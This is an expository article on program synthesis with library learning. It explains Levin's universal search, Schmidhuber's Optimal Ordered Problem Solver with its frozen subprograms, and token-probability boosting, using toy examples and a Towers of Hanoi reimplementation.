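# Library learning and the reuse of frozen subprograms in self-improving program synthesis

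## How program search works and why earlier solutions matter

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, such as a list of input-output examples or a test that a correct program must pass. Alonzo Church posed an early version of the problem, for circuits, in 1957. Many synthesizers start each task from scratch. Others store the programs that solved earlier tasks, so that later searches can call them, copy them, or use them as evidence about where to look. A frozen subprogram is a stored program that later searches can read, call and copy but cannot overwrite. The stored programs form a library, and in library learning the system builds this library itself from the tasks it has solved. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) gave the idea of reusing earlier solutions a general form, and by 2025 language-model agents were writing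 and storing their own skills.

The hope is that a system will get faster with each task it solves, and perhaps use that speed to get faster still. Whether saving old programs can make this happen depends on what takes up the time in a program search.

### A search small enough to follow by hand

*Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) states the problem in a common modern form. A grammar defines the language, a set of input-output pairs defines the goal, and a program solves the task if it gives the right output for every input. For example, a toy language might have four symbols, called tokens. Three are instructions that act on a single number: by2 doubles it, inc adds 1 and dec subtracts 1. The fourth, halt, ends the program. The specification has two examples: 3 must become 11, and 5 must become 19.

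A synthesizer can try every program in order of length, starting with the empty program, then the three programs with one instruction, the nine with two and the 27 with three. The program inc fails because it turns 3 into 4, and by2 by2 fails because it turns 3 into 12. The search stops at by2 by2 dec, which turns 3 into 11 and 5 into 19. No other program of up to three instructions passes. There are 40 programs of up to three instructions, so the synthesizer tests at most 40 candidates.

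Testing one candidate program takes little computation, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With k instructions there are k^L programs of length L, so making the program one instruction longer multiplies the work by k. Schmidhuber ran his experiments in a language of 73 tokens, which allows about 11 trillion programs of seven tokens. If all tokens are equally likely, each of these programs has probability (1/73)^7, or about 9 in 10^14. Schmidhuber estimated that finding a particular one he wanted would take several years on a desktop computer of the day. In any realistic amount of time, success therefore depends on which candidates the search tries first.

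### Priors and description length

A prior is the probability that the searcher gives each program before testing it, and it sets how much search time the program gets. Schmidhuber calls it the bias. The simplest prior makes all tokens equally likely and multiplies their probabilities. In the toy language each of the four tokens has probability 1/4, so by2 by2 dec halt has probability 1/256. The halt token matters because, without an end marker, the probabilities of all programs of any single length would add up to 1, leaving none for other lengths. A prior can also include knowledge of syntax. Many programming languages require an opening bracket after "While", so the bracket can have probability 1 at that point. Tokens with probability 1 don't lower a program's probability, so a long program need not be unlikely.

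A program's probability can also be expressed as a length in bits. Writing down one of four equally likely tokens takes two bits, so the toy solution takes eight, which matches its probability of 2^-8, or 1/256. In general, a program with probability P has a description length of −log2 P bits, the number needed to write it in a code that has shorter codewords for likelier programs. A program of seven tokens, each chosen from 73 equally likely ones, takes about 43 bits.

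Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, traces the preference for short programs to Occam's razor and to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which weights a program of length l by 2^-l. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) gives a small example of such a prior. Its language has five instructions and a halt symbol, so a program of L instructions takes (L + 1) log2 6 bits, rounded up. The 625 programs with four instructions are 13 bits each and together have a little under 8% of the probability, while the 78,125 programs with seven instructions are 21 bits each and together have less than 4%.

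### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method that turns a prior into a timetable. The idea behind it is familiar from simpler cases. A programmer who does not know whether depth-first or breadth-first search will suit a problem can run both side by side, with half the time for each, and will lose at most a factor of two against the better choice. Levin's method does this with every program at once, in shares that follow the prior:

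1. Set a time limit T = 1.
2. Test every program q whose runtime, including the time to create and check it, is below P(q) times T.
3. If no program has solved the task, double T and repeat step 2.

Nobody knows the runtimes in advance, so the searcher starts each program and stops it when its share of the time runs out. If each token in the toy language takes one step and the check takes none, the empty program is tested when T reaches 8, the one-instruction programs at 64, and the two-instruction programs at 256. The searcher reaches `by2 by2 dec` at 2,048. Repeating programs across phases adds little time because each phase is twice as long as the previous one, so about half of the total time goes into the last phase.

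A program p that needs t(p) steps finishes only once T exceeds t(p)/P(p). The search is therefore slower than p by a factor of about 1/P(p), which is 2 to the power of p's description length. That factor does not grow with the problem instance, so theorists call the method asymptotically optimal. It can still be far too large for the search to be useful, as Levin acknowledged. Schmidhuber quotes him as saying that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search* gives 50 bits as a modest length for a useful program in a general-purpose language, and 50 bits already mean a slowdown of about 10^15.

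People who know the domain can reduce the constant by hand. Schaul and Schmidhuber did so with two existing solvers for logical formulas. One was fast on formulas that have a solution but never halted on the rest, and the other was slower but could handle both kinds. Their language gave a third of the time to the slow solver, a third to the fast solver with its first random seed, and a third to the fast solver with all its other seeds, so the mixture never took more than three times as long as the better of the two solvers. On 100 formulas, half of them without a solution, it was slower by a roughly constant factor than an oracle given the best solver and seed in advance. A language this narrow can express little except the two solvers built into it.

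Levin's search cannot acquire such knowledge on its own. It returns a solution and stops, then starts the next task from T = 1 with the same P. Asymptotic analysis does not show this limitation because it ignores constant factors, and experience could reduce only the constant factor.

### Bias-optimality, and what past solutions can add

Schmidhuber's measure of a good searcher takes the prior as given and asks only how well the searcher divides its time. Let P(p | r) be the prior probability of program p for problem r, and t(p, r) the time it takes to create p and test it on r. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for every total search time Tmax, it is certain to solve any problem r that has a solution p with

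t(p, r) ≤ P(p | r) · Tmax / n.

A searcher with n = 1 is bias-optimal, meaning that it spends on each candidate no more than the candidate's probability times the total search time. The number n is how many times longer than this ideal a searcher may take with the same prior. If the solution has probability 1/1,000 and runs for 10 steps, an ideal searcher needs 10,000 steps in all. A searcher with n = 8, the value Schmidhuber derives for the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, needs at most 80,000.

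A bias-optimal searcher divides its time well for the prior it has, but the prior may be poor. Even with n = 1, the searcher will fail if its prior gives the right program one chance in 10^15. Once n is small, any large gain has to come from making the right program more probable, which is the same as making its description shorter.

Solomonoff recognized in the 1980s that a solver reusing components of old solutions can write new ones in fewer bits. Later systems go further and make compression itself the aim of learning. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic mutual information between the past data and the new solution, which is the number of bits by which the past data shorten the solution's shortest description. Ten shared bits therefore allow a speed-up of at most about a thousand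 times. Nobody can calculate this limit for a real library, because no algorithm finds shortest descriptions in general.

Schmidhuber grants that most possible pairs of programs share no information, so knowing one does not help find the other. But he argues that the tasks people care about do not arrive at random. Teachers set increasingly difficult exercises with similar solutions, and in optimization the next task is usually to beat the best result so far. That seems right, but it means the benefit of earlier solutions depends heavily on how someone orders the tasks. Schmidhuber notes that working through a badly chosen sequence of training tasks can take longer than solving the final task directly.

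### Language models as program generators

Language models have changed where the prior comes from, since they assign a probability to every string of text. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) prompts a model with the input-output examples and a request for a program that fits them. The model's distribution over replies serves as the prior over source code. The system samples programs from this distribution, runs them and checks the results, rather than listing programs from short to long. A program with probability P turns up about once in 1/P samples, so improbable programs still take a long time to find. But because the model was trained on a great deal of human code, it can assign a relatively high probability to an ordinary program of many lines that would be out of reach under a prior with equal token probabilities.

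Hinnerichs and colleagues observe that when a model is sampled for programs in a language that is rare in its training data, it tends to use familiar functions that the language lacks, and a new sample mostly repeats the mistake. In their benchmarks, the best model's proposals solved at most a third of the tasks outright. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) reports that independent samples from the strongest models often differ little in what they compute. Asking for a list of algorithms first and then for code raised the number of tasks with at least one correct program. Achille and Soatto warn on theoretical grounds that a system that draws programs and runs each one to its end can have an infinite expected running time, even if every program eventually halts. It should therefore divide its time among several candidates, much as Levin's search does.

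The model can also guide enumeration. The Narcissus system samples a handful of proposals once per task, then builds programs from the grammar, preferring rules that the proposals use in the same surrounding context. Every rule keeps a score above zero, so the search can still reach the right program when the proposals are misleading. On ARC, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, Narcissus solved 40% of the tasks, while the raw proposals solved 13%. Narcissus also turns fragments that recur in the proposals into new grammar rules, which Hinnerichs and colleagues compare to library learning. However, these fragments come only from proposals for the current task, not from tasks the system has already solved.

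### What a system can carry from one task to the next

A program synthesizer can carry over what it learned from a task by storing programs, changing its prior or changing its search procedure. The toy language is enough to show how these differ.

Reusing stored programs shortens the solutions the system has to find. Suppose the next task is to turn 3 into 43 and 5 into 75. Without memory, the shortest answer is by2 by2 dec by2 by2 dec. With halt, it takes 14 bits, so its probability is 1 in 16,384. If the system has stored its earlier solution as a single token, the answer is that token twice, followed by halt, and with five equally likely tokens its probability is 1 in 125. Adding the token lowers the probability of each of the others, so programs that don't use it become less likely. The long form of the same answer, for instance, drops to 1 in 78,125.

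Changing the prior redistributes probability among programs without changing the language. Adaptive Levin search, which Schmidhuber and colleagues published in 1997, raises the probability of a program that has worked and lowers that of the alternatives, by an amount that depends on a learning rate. After its first success, the toy system might give by2 a probability of 1/2, dec 1/4, and inc and halt 1/8 each. The answer to the task with 43 and 75 then becomes eight times more likely. But if the next task is to add 3, its answer, inc inc inc, has become sixteen times less likely. Schmidhuber calls this danger overfitting and considers the size of such adjustments rather arbitrary.

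In adaptive Levin search, the designer also fixes the rule that adjusts the prior, and experience does not improve the rule. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver can get past that limit because a candidate program may begin with instructions that rewrite the probabilities of later tokens, for example by favouring the tokens of a stored program. Schmidhuber calls this metasearching. Search adaptation is a broader term for any change a system makes, based on its own experience, to which programs it tries and in what order. The rewriting instructions are ordinary code, so the solver has to find them as it would any other program, and the time they take counts against the candidate that contains them.

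## Storing solved programs in fixed memory

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, works through its tasks in a given order and keeps the programs that solve them. It writes its code into one row of memory cells, numbered from 1 upwards, with one token per cell. Once a program has solved a task, OOPS makes that program's cells read-only, and the program becomes a frozen subprogram. The user may also put programs in the read-only region before the first task. This region never shrinks, so a program stays in it even after a better one has replaced it.

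Each task also has its own tape, which holds the input, intermediate results, and the current position in the code and token probabilities. The same code can therefore run on several tasks. A program under test can write freely on the tapes, and OOPS restores them after the test.

### How OOPS divides its time

OOPS keeps track of two addresses. The address a_frozen marks the last read-only cell, and a_last marks the start of the most recent successful program. For task n, Schmidhuber gives the following procedure, which he calls Method 3.1:

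1. Set the time limit T to 2.
2. Spend at most T/2 on programs that begin with the code from a_last to a_frozen, and test them on task n only.
3. Spend at most T/2 on fresh programs that begin in the first free cell, a_frozen + 1, and test them on all tasks from 1 to n.
4. If no program has passed, double T and return to step 2.
5. Once a program passes, move a_frozen to its last token. If the program was fresh, also move a_last to its first token. Go on to task n + 1.

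Within each half, OOPS shares out the time by Levin's rule, so a program can run for at most its probability times T/2.

Suppose a program in cells 1 to 5 has solved tasks 1 and 2. For task 3, OOPS spends half its time running that program on the new task and, if that fails, extending it with tokens starting in cell 6. It spends the other half testing new programs that start in cell 6. If three extra tokens are enough, the frozen program grows to cells 1 to 8 and a_last stays at 1. If a new four-token program succeeds first, it occupies cells 6 to 9 and a_last moves to 6. The older program stays in cells 1 to 5, where later programs can still call it.

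A fresh program has not been tested on earlier tasks, so OOPS runs it on every task and counts the total time against the program's limit. If a program needs 100 steps per task and there are 30 tasks, it uses 3,000 steps as a fresh program but only 100 as a continuation. OOPS keeps extending the same program as long as that solves new tasks sooner than starting afresh. The half of the search spent on fresh programs is still useful because a program that has been repeatedly extended can become long and awkward. In Schmidhuber's experiment, OOPS extended one such program through tasks 2 to 5, and then a short fresh program solved tasks 1 to 6 and replaced it.

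Sometimes only the newest task matters, for instance when each task is to beat the best result so far. Schmidhuber then tests fresh programs only on that task. This saves time, but the latest program may no longer solve the earlier tasks.

### Self-delimiting programs

The toy language with by2, inc and dec needed a halt token to mark where a program ends. OOPS doesn't need one because it runs each program while writing it. It places a token, executes it and checks whether the program has solved the task. OOPS adds another token only when execution reaches the first empty cell, and a loop may run for a long time before that happens. A program ends when it solves its task or runs into an error, because execution then never reaches the empty cell. Such programs are called self-delimiting because their own execution determines their length. Levin and Gregory Chaitin studied them in the 1970s.

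Suppose task 1 is to turn 3 into 11. OOPS places by2 and gets 6, places another by2 and gets 12, then places dec and gets 11. The check succeeds, so the program is complete at three tokens. On any one task, no complete program can be the beginning of another, because execution would have stopped before the extra tokens. The probabilities of all complete programs therefore add up to at most 1. This bound is necessary for the searcher to divide its time among programs in proportion to their probabilities.

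A program's length can differ from task to task. Suppose task 2 is to turn 5 into 38. The frozen code `by2 by2 dec` gives 10, then 20, then 19. Execution then reaches the empty cell, so OOPS tries a fourth token, and with `by2` the result is 38.

Running programs as they grow also saves work, because programs that begin with the same tokens can share one run of those tokens. Schmidhuber's search procedure, Try, treats the possible programs as a tree. It follows one branch token by token, multiplying the token probabilities as it goes, until the program succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Then it goes back to the last point where a token is still untested. Try records the old content of every tape cell that a program changes, and uses these records to restore the tape to its state at that point. Undoing the changes takes no longer than making them did.

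### Why a continuation keeps the earlier solutions

OOPS tests continuations only on the new task, n, because a program that starts at a_last and solves task n also solves tasks 1 to n − 1 (Schmidhuber's Observation 3.1).

The proof is by induction. With one task there is nothing to prove. For n > 1, assume that the frozen code from a_last onwards solves the first n − 1 tasks. A continuation begins with exactly this code, which no program can have changed. On any earlier task, the frozen code runs as before, solves the task and stops before execution reaches the cell after a_frozen, so the new tokens have no effect. A continuation that solves task n therefore solves all n tasks. In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, a conference paper on OOPS, Schmidhuber uses this argument to justify leaving a_last in place for as long as continuations succeed.

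In the toy example, `by2 by2 dec by2` solves both tasks. Starting from 3, it gives 6, 12 and 11, and stops before the fourth token. If programs always ran to their last token, the argument would fail, because this one would turn 3 into 22. OOPS would then have to test every continuation on all the earlier tasks.

The example also shows that a program can "solve" several tasks in only a weak sense. This program gives 11 for 3 and 38 for 5 only because a check after each instruction stops it at the right moment. There would be no such check for an input whose answer nobody knows. The protection in Observation 3.1 covers only tasks that a program has already passed, with their tests attached, and not similar tasks, which limits any safety argument that relies on it.

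The proof also assumes that frozen code runs on an old task exactly as it did the first time. This requires that the task start from the same state and that nothing added to the store later change what the old code does.

### How freezing changes the prior

When the toy system turned its first solution into a fifth token, the probability of each of the other four fell from 1/4 to 1/5. OOPS avoids this loss because its language already includes the instructions for accessing stored code before any code is stored.

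Suppose the toy language has such an instruction, old, from the beginning. It then has five tokens throughout, including the halt token, which makes the probabilities easier to compare. Before the first success, any program that executes old stops with an error. Once by2 by2 dec is in the store, old old halt turns 3 into 43 and has probability 1/125. The long version, by2 by2 dec by2 by2 dec halt, has probability 1/78,125 both before and after the first success. Including old from the beginning lowers the probability of the first solution from 1/256 to 1/625.

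In the 2004 journal version of his paper, Schmidhuber states the general result (Observation 3.5) that OOPS stays close to bias-optimal with respect to both the initial prior and each later prior that includes more frozen code. Freezing a program can raise the probability of other programs from zero to a positive value. Unlike the adjustments in adaptive Levin search, it does not lower the probability of programs that already worked.

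Stored code can still add some running time. A program that calls an item not yet stored stops at once and leaves most of its time share unused. Once the item is stored, the program can use that share, so OOPS may take longer to reach a solution that doesn't use stored code, though no longer than its bound allows. Schmidhuber wrote in 2002 that where old solutions don't help, OOPS "will not suffer" from them. In the journal version, he made the weaker claim that they will not significantly slow it down.

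According to Observation 3.4, no bias-optimal searcher with the same initial prior and frozen code as OOPS can solve the current tasks substantially faster.

Observation 3.6 applies when some frozen program can already solve the new task. OOPS then only has to find a program that computes the frozen program's start address and jumps there. The new solution is at least as probable as the most probable such program, however long the frozen program is. In Schmidhuber's language, for instance, `c3` produces the number 3, and `oldq` calls the stored program numbered 3. If all 73 tokens are equally likely, `c3 oldq` has probability 1 in 5,329. Larger numbers tend to take more tokens. Calling program 11 could take `c5 by2 inc oldq`, which has probability of about 1 in 28 million, so stored code gets harder to reach as the store grows.

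### The factor of eight

Suppose a program p solves the current tasks in k steps and has probability P(p). A bias-optimal searcher finds a solution within k/P(p) steps. Schmidhuber shows that OOPS needs at most about 8k/P(p) steps, because three sources of overhead can each double the search time.

The first loss comes from splitting the time between continuations and fresh programs. With a time limit of T, p can run for P(p) · T/2 steps, so it finishes once T reaches 2k/P(p). OOPS reaches this limit by repeatedly doubling T, as Levin's search does, which brings the total to 4k/P(p). Finally, Try must undo each tested program's changes to the tapes, which can take as long as the tests themselves and raises the total to 8k/P(p).

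This count assumes that one of the doubled limits is close to what p needs. If a limit falls just short, the next is almost twice as long as necessary, and the total can approach 16k/P(p). Schmidhuber also leaves out hardware overhead and expects the total slowdown on an ordinary computer to stay below a factor of about 100. These factors matter little when 1/P(p) is in the billions.

The bound depends on the initial prior and the code already in the store, because both affect P(p). For a continuation, only the tokens after a_frozen count towards P(p). If a frozen program of 50 tokens needs two more, and the 73 possible tokens are equally likely, P(p) is again 1 in 5,329. With an empty store, the search would have to find all 52 tokens.

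OOPS freezes the first program that passes, without checking whether another solution would be more useful later. The bound does not measure how good the store is. It covers only the current task, given the programs already frozen, so a different early solution might have made the whole sequence faster.

OOPS keeps searching for faster programs even when it already has the best possible one. In 2002 Schmidhuber estimated that this could waste up to half of all future search time. In the journal version he raised the figure to three quarters, which is consistent with losing a factor of two to the split and another to the doubling. In 2002 he also called OOPS, "in a quite pragmatic sense", the fastest general way of solving one task after another. In the later text he wrote that bias-optimality is a restricted kind of optimality and may not always be the right one.

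### Continuing, calling and copying

A later program can use frozen code in three main ways. It can continue the latest program, call any stored program, or copy stored code to its tape and edit the copy.

A continuation runs the latest successful program from its first token and adds new tokens at the end. OOPS reserves half its time for this. The new tokens have to work with whatever the frozen part has left on the tape. In Schmidhuber's experiment, the first task was to write a 1 followed by a 2, and OOPS solved it with `defnp 2toD`. For two 1s followed by two 2s, it appended `grt c2 c2 endnp`.

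A program can call any stored program at any point, and when the called program finishes, execution resumes at the token after the call. For example, inc followed by a call to by2 by2 dec turns 3 into 15. A program that continues by2 by2 dec could not run inc first. The oldq instruction treats the called program as having no inputs or outputs of its own, a choice Schmidhuber describes as somewhat arbitrary. Continuing and calling are both direct reuse, meaning that a stored item appears unaltered in the solution of a further task.

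The third option is to edit a copy. The instruction `getq` copies a stored program onto the tape, other instructions insert, move or delete parts of it, and `bsf` runs the result. This is soft reuse, in which the stored program serves as a model for a new one. Changing the last token of `by2 by2 dec` to `inc` gives a program that turns 3 into 13. Writing these three tokens from scratch would take less search, but copying can save a great deal of search when a long program needs only a small change. OOPS then freezes the short program that makes and edits the copy. The edited copy disappears with the rest of the tape's contents, so every later run has to make it again.

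Schmidhuber compares this with a 1977 proposal by M. Tsukamoto for self-modifying code. Programmers usually avoid programs that change their own instructions because they can no longer rely on the code they wrote. Tsukamoto suggested putting the modified code on the run-time stack, a temporary working area, where it can run and then be discarded without changing the original.

Frozen code can also guide the search itself, through an instruction called boostq.

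Freezing fixes a program's text, but what the program does also depends on the data it runs on. For example, `by2 by2 dec` gives 11 from 3 and 43 from 11, and each caller can use the result differently. Frozen code can also use the tape to choose which stored program to call, so the same tokens may call different programs on different tasks. Because their text is fixed, stored programs can rely on one another. If program 3 calls program 1, a change to program 1 could break both.

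### A Hanoi solver in six tokens

A small reimplementation from 2026, *oops-towers-of-hanoi*, makes it easy to follow frozen code through several tasks. It belongs to the Sutro Group's *Schmidhuber Problems*, a collection that rebuilds well-known early machine-learning experiments as baselines for research on data movement. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack from peg 0 to peg 2, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

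The language has four tokens, which use a frame that lists the source, target and spare pegs, in that order, and starts as (0, 2, 1). M moves the top disk from the source to the target, SD swaps target and spare, and SA swaps source and spare. C calls the most recently frozen program, which starts with the caller's frame. After the call, the interpreter restores the frame to its value just before the call.

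The search goes through programs in order of length. It solves one disk with M, and two disks with SD M SD M SA M, the 2,461st candidate. For three disks it finds SD C SD M SA C, the 3,232nd candidate, in which C calls the two-disk solver:

| Token | Frame afterwards | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 2, 1) | All three disks are on peg 0 |
| SD | (0, 1, 2) | Peg 1 becomes the target |
| C | (0, 1, 2) | The two-disk solver moves the two smaller disks from peg 0 to peg 1 |
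| SD | (0, 2, 1) | Peg 2 becomes the target again |
| M | (0, 2, 1) | The largest disk moves from peg 0 to peg 2 |
| SA | (1, 2, 0) | Peg 1 becomes the source |
| C | (1, 2, 0) | The two-disk solver moves the two smaller disks from peg 1 to peg 2 |

The two calls take three moves each and the largest disk takes one, so the program makes seven moves, the minimum for three disks. The program is correct, but the trace in the project's documentation restores the wrong frame after the first call. It therefore shows the largest disk moving to peg 1, where the two smaller disks already are.

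The call makes the solution much shorter. The documentation gives an estimate of about 21 tokens for a three-disk solver without calls, but 15 are enough: M SD M SA M SA SD M SA SD M SD M SA M. There are about 1.4 billion programs of up to 15 tokens, compared with 5,460 of up to six. The project has not run the search without stored programs, so any speed-up is unmeasured. The designers also made the interpreter restore the frame after each call, which they estimate shortens the recursive program from about ten tokens to six.

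The same six tokens also solve the puzzle with four disks and, in the project's checks, with up to 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. From four disks onwards, the system needs no further search because the latest text, which it tries first, works. But it is not obvious that this is the same frozen program.

When the system freezes a program, it ties that program's calls to whichever program was latest at the time. The frozen three-disk solver therefore always calls the two-disk solver. If the three-disk solver ran on four disks, it would move the three smaller ones to peg 2 and leave the largest on peg 0. The four-disk solver has the same text but calls the three-disk solver. Once the system has solved ten disks, the store contains eight programs with identical text, each calling a different program.

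It makes more sense to count these as eight programs, because what a program does depends on both its tokens and what its calls refer to. Both have to stay fixed if old solutions are to keep working. Suppose C always called the newest program in the store. Once the four-disk solver was added, the three-disk solver would call it, the four-disk solver would call itself, and neither would ever stop, because the language has no way to test whether any disks are left. The proof of Observation 3.1 would also fail, since adding a program would change what the older ones do. Schmidhuber's oldq calls a program by its number, so a fixed number always calls the same program.

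The solvers for three or more disks all have the same text, so counting reuse by comparing text finds only one program. Following the calls shows that each of these solvers directly reuses the one before it. This chain ends at the two-disk solver, which makes no calls, so no program reuses the one-disk solver. The same six-token text would also have worked for two disks, but the search tries M before C and found the version without calls first.

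Schmidhuber's own Hanoi solver is a simpler case. It builds a procedure that calls itself with one fewer disk and returns when none are left, so the same code at the same address solved the puzzle for every size up to 30 disks.

### Limits that Schmidhuber acknowledges

OOPS does not break a hard task into easier ones. A candidate program may generate subgoals while it runs, but OOPS freezes code only after a program has solved the whole task. Schmidhuber considers a variant that works on several tasks at once and freezes code as soon as one of them is solved. If the frozen code proves a poor starting point for the remaining tasks, the search has to begin again, and he cannot guarantee that this process will ever settle.

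Any speed-up therefore has to come from the sequence of tasks that someone else supplies, which is why Schmidhuber put the word "ordered" in the name. OOPS cannot recognize or rearrange a bad sequence, and it does not predict future tasks and prepare for them. Schmidhuber illustrates this with an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2^n. The left box is better in each of the first nine trials, so a search based on past results will settle on it. In the tenth trial, the left box contains 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024, and the right box is better from then on. A good learner would work out the pattern and switch to the right box by the tenth trial.

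OOPS also needs an environment that it can reset, because each candidate has to start from the same state. A simulated robot arm can return exactly to its starting position after a failed program, but a physical arm may have knocked something over. Schmidhuber wrote in 2002 that OOPS becomes a heuristic method in environments that can't be reset, and in 2004 that it loses parts of its theoretical foundation there. The proof of Observation 3.1 also depends on resetting, because frozen code can repeat its earlier success only if the task starts as it did before.

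## Programs that change the search itself

A stored program can speed up a later search even if the later solution never calls or copies it. It is evidence about which tokens tend to appear in working programs, so the searcher can try those tokens sooner. This is an example of search adaptation, which changes how readily the searcher picks each building block, whereas adding to a library gives it more blocks to pick from.

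A solution may call a stored program, or the program may only help the searcher find the solution sooner. Deleting the program breaks the solution only in the first case. Some systems combine code reuse with changes to the search. DreamCoder, for instance, builds a library by compressing solved programs and also trains a neural network to guide its search.

### How opening tokens change the odds for later ones

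OOPS keeps its token probabilities on the task's tape, where the program being tested can change them. Each token's score starts at 1, and its probability is its score divided by the sum of all scores. OOPS runs each token as soon as it places it, so a program's opening tokens can change the scores before OOPS chooses the rest. Schmidhuber points out in his conference paper that this is why OOPS needs to run programs while it writes them, which Levin's search does not.

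Several instructions change the scores. `incQ` raises one token's score by 1 and `decQ` lowers it by 1. Others save sets of scores and switch between them. At least two tokens must keep a positive score, so that OOPS always has a choice. The instruction that mattered most in the experiment is `boostq`. It takes the index of a program that OOPS has frozen and, each time a token occurs in that program, raises the token's score by the number of tokens in the language. It ignores the order of the tokens. Schmidhuber suggests that a designer could add more elaborate instructions, such as one that looks for combinations of tokens that recur in frozen programs.

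Suppose the toy language has the tokens `by2`, `inc`, `dec` and `boost`, each with a score of 1, and `boost` acts on the stored program `by2 by2 dec`. It adds 4 to a token's score each time the token appears there, so `by2` rises to 9 and `dec` to 5. For the rest of the program, `by2` has probability 9/16, `dec` 5/16, and `inc` and `boost` 1/16 each. The program `by2 by2 dec by2 by2 dec` turns 3 into 43 and has probability 1 in 4,096 without `boost`. Putting `boost` in front makes it one token longer but raises its probability to about 1 in 409.

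This drawback affects only programs that begin with `boost`. The tokens `inc inc inc` have probability 1/4,096 after `boost`, but still have probability 1/64 without it. The toy system spends a quarter of its time on programs that begin with `boost` and divides the rest as before.

When a test ends, Try restores the old scores along with everything else on the tape. A change outlasts the search only if the program succeeds, because OOPS then freezes the whole program, including the tokens that changed the scores. Any continuation of that program runs those tokens again and so starts with the changed probabilities, while a fresh program starts with the original ones. OOPS never removes a frozen program, but later programs don't have to use it.

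### Sixty tasks in four days

Schmidhuber first tried OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi without training it on anything else. The n-th task was to solve the puzzle for every stack of up to n disks. The language had 71 instructions, and the system solved nothing beyond three disks in a week on an ordinary PC.

He then placed 30 easier tasks before the 30 Hanoi tasks. In each easier task, a program receives a number n and must write n 1s followed by n 2s (1^n 2^n). He added two instructions, one for writing a 1 and one for writing a 2, which brought the language to 73 instructions. Both kinds of task have short recursive solutions. For example, a program can write the pattern for n by writing a 1, then the pattern for n − 1, then a 2. A program gets no credit for a partial solution.

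| Tasks solved | Time steps so far | Approximate time | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1^n 2^n, n = 1 | 480,000 | Under a second | `defnp 2toD` |
| 1^n 2^n, n = 2 to 5 | 3 billion | Under an hour | Continuations of the first program |
| 1^n 2^n, n = 6 | 30.7 billion | 0.3 days | `defnp c1 calltp c2 endnp` |
| 1^n 2^n, n = 7 to 30 | 30.7 billion | 20 milliseconds later | The same five tokens |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | 30.7 billion | Under a millisecond later | `mvdsk` |
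| Hanoi, 2 disks | 260 billion | More than a day | `c4 c3 cpn c4 by2 c3 by2 exec` |
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 541 billion | 3 days | `c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp` |
| Hanoi, 4 to 30 disks | 679 billion | 4 days | The same ten tokens |

The five-token program that solved the sixth task is general. Its `defnp` token begins a procedure that stops if its input is 0 and otherwise subtracts 1 from it. `calltp` makes the procedure call itself, and `endnp` completes the procedure and runs it. `c1` and `c2` supply the numbers of the instructions that write a 1 and a 2.

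The last seven tokens of the Hanoi solver build a procedure in the same way. The procedure swaps two pegs, calls itself, moves a disk, swaps two pegs again, and calls itself once more. OOPS found this program on the three-disk task, and it works for any number of disks. The remaining 27 tasks added about a quarter to the total time because the puzzle needs so many moves, more than a billion with 30 disks.

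### An old program as a guide

The first three tokens of the Hanoi solver use an earlier program, the general 1^n 2^n solver, to change the search. `c3` produces the number 3, `dec` reduces it to 2, and `boostq` raises the scores of the tokens in the second frozen program, which is the 1^n 2^n solver. This makes `defnp`, `calltp` and `endnp` much more likely, and the Hanoi procedure needs all three. It does not need the other two boosted tokens, `c1` and `c2`. The Hanoi solver never calls the 1^n 2^n solver, which would be useless because writing 1s and 2s moves no disks.

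Schmidhuber calculates the effect of `boostq` from the tokens' scores. Before the Hanoi tasks, he had boosted `c3`, `c4`, `c5`, `by2`, `dec` and `boostq` by hand. These six tokens each had a score of 74 and the other 67 each had a score of 1, for a total of 511. After `boostq` raised the scores of five more tokens, the total was 876.

| Part of the program | With `boostq` | Without `boostq` |
|---|---|---|
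| `c3 dec boostq` | (74/511)^3, or 0.003 | Not needed |
| `c4`, `c3` and `c5` in the procedure | (74/876)^3, or 0.0006 | (74/511)^3, or 0.003 |
| `defnp`, `calltp` twice, `endnp` | (74/876)^4, or 5 in 10^5 | (1/511)^4, or 1.5 in 10^11 |
| Whole program | 9.3 in 10^11 | 4.5 in 10^14 |

The program with `boostq` is three tokens longer than the bare procedure but about 2,100 times as likely. Schmidhuber rounds the speed-up to "a factor of 1000 or so". If the bare procedure has no boosts of any kind, its probability is 9 in 10^14, and the ratio is also roughly 1,000.

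The gain comes from the four places where the procedure uses `defnp`, `calltp` or `endnp`. The right token became 43 times as likely in each place, for a combined factor of about 3.5 million. The three opening tokens divide this gain by about 330, and the lower probabilities of `c3`, `c4` and `c5` divide it by another five.

The system therefore learned something quite modest from one kind of task that it could use in the other, namely that three of its 73 tokens were worth trying again. It did not have to discover how to write a recursive procedure, because Schmidhuber had built `defnp`, `calltp` and `endnp` into the initial language. Still, the earlier solution did change the search, and measuring the store's value only by how often later programs call it would miss this effect.

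### What the factor of 1,000 rests on

Schmidhuber calculated the speed-up rather than measuring it. Measuring it was impractical, because he estimates that finding the seven-token procedure without `boostq` would have taken several years. In the actual runs, the untrained system had no general solver after a week, while the trained one had a solver after about three days, which shows only a speed-up of at least two. The calculation also covers only one particular program, and the untrained system might have found a different solver sooner, since a search stops at the first program that passes.

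The hand-set boosts helped the search a great deal. Schmidhuber gave the task-specific instructions the numbers 1 to 5, which are easy to produce. He boosted `c1` and `c2` for the first 30 tasks, then withdrew those boosts and boosted `c3`, `c4` and `c5` for the Hanoi tasks, so in each phase the system was more likely to try the instructions it needed. The boosts also explain why the Hanoi solver produces the number 2 with `c3 dec` instead of `c2`. By then `c2` had probability 1/511, and `c3 dec` was about eleven times as likely.

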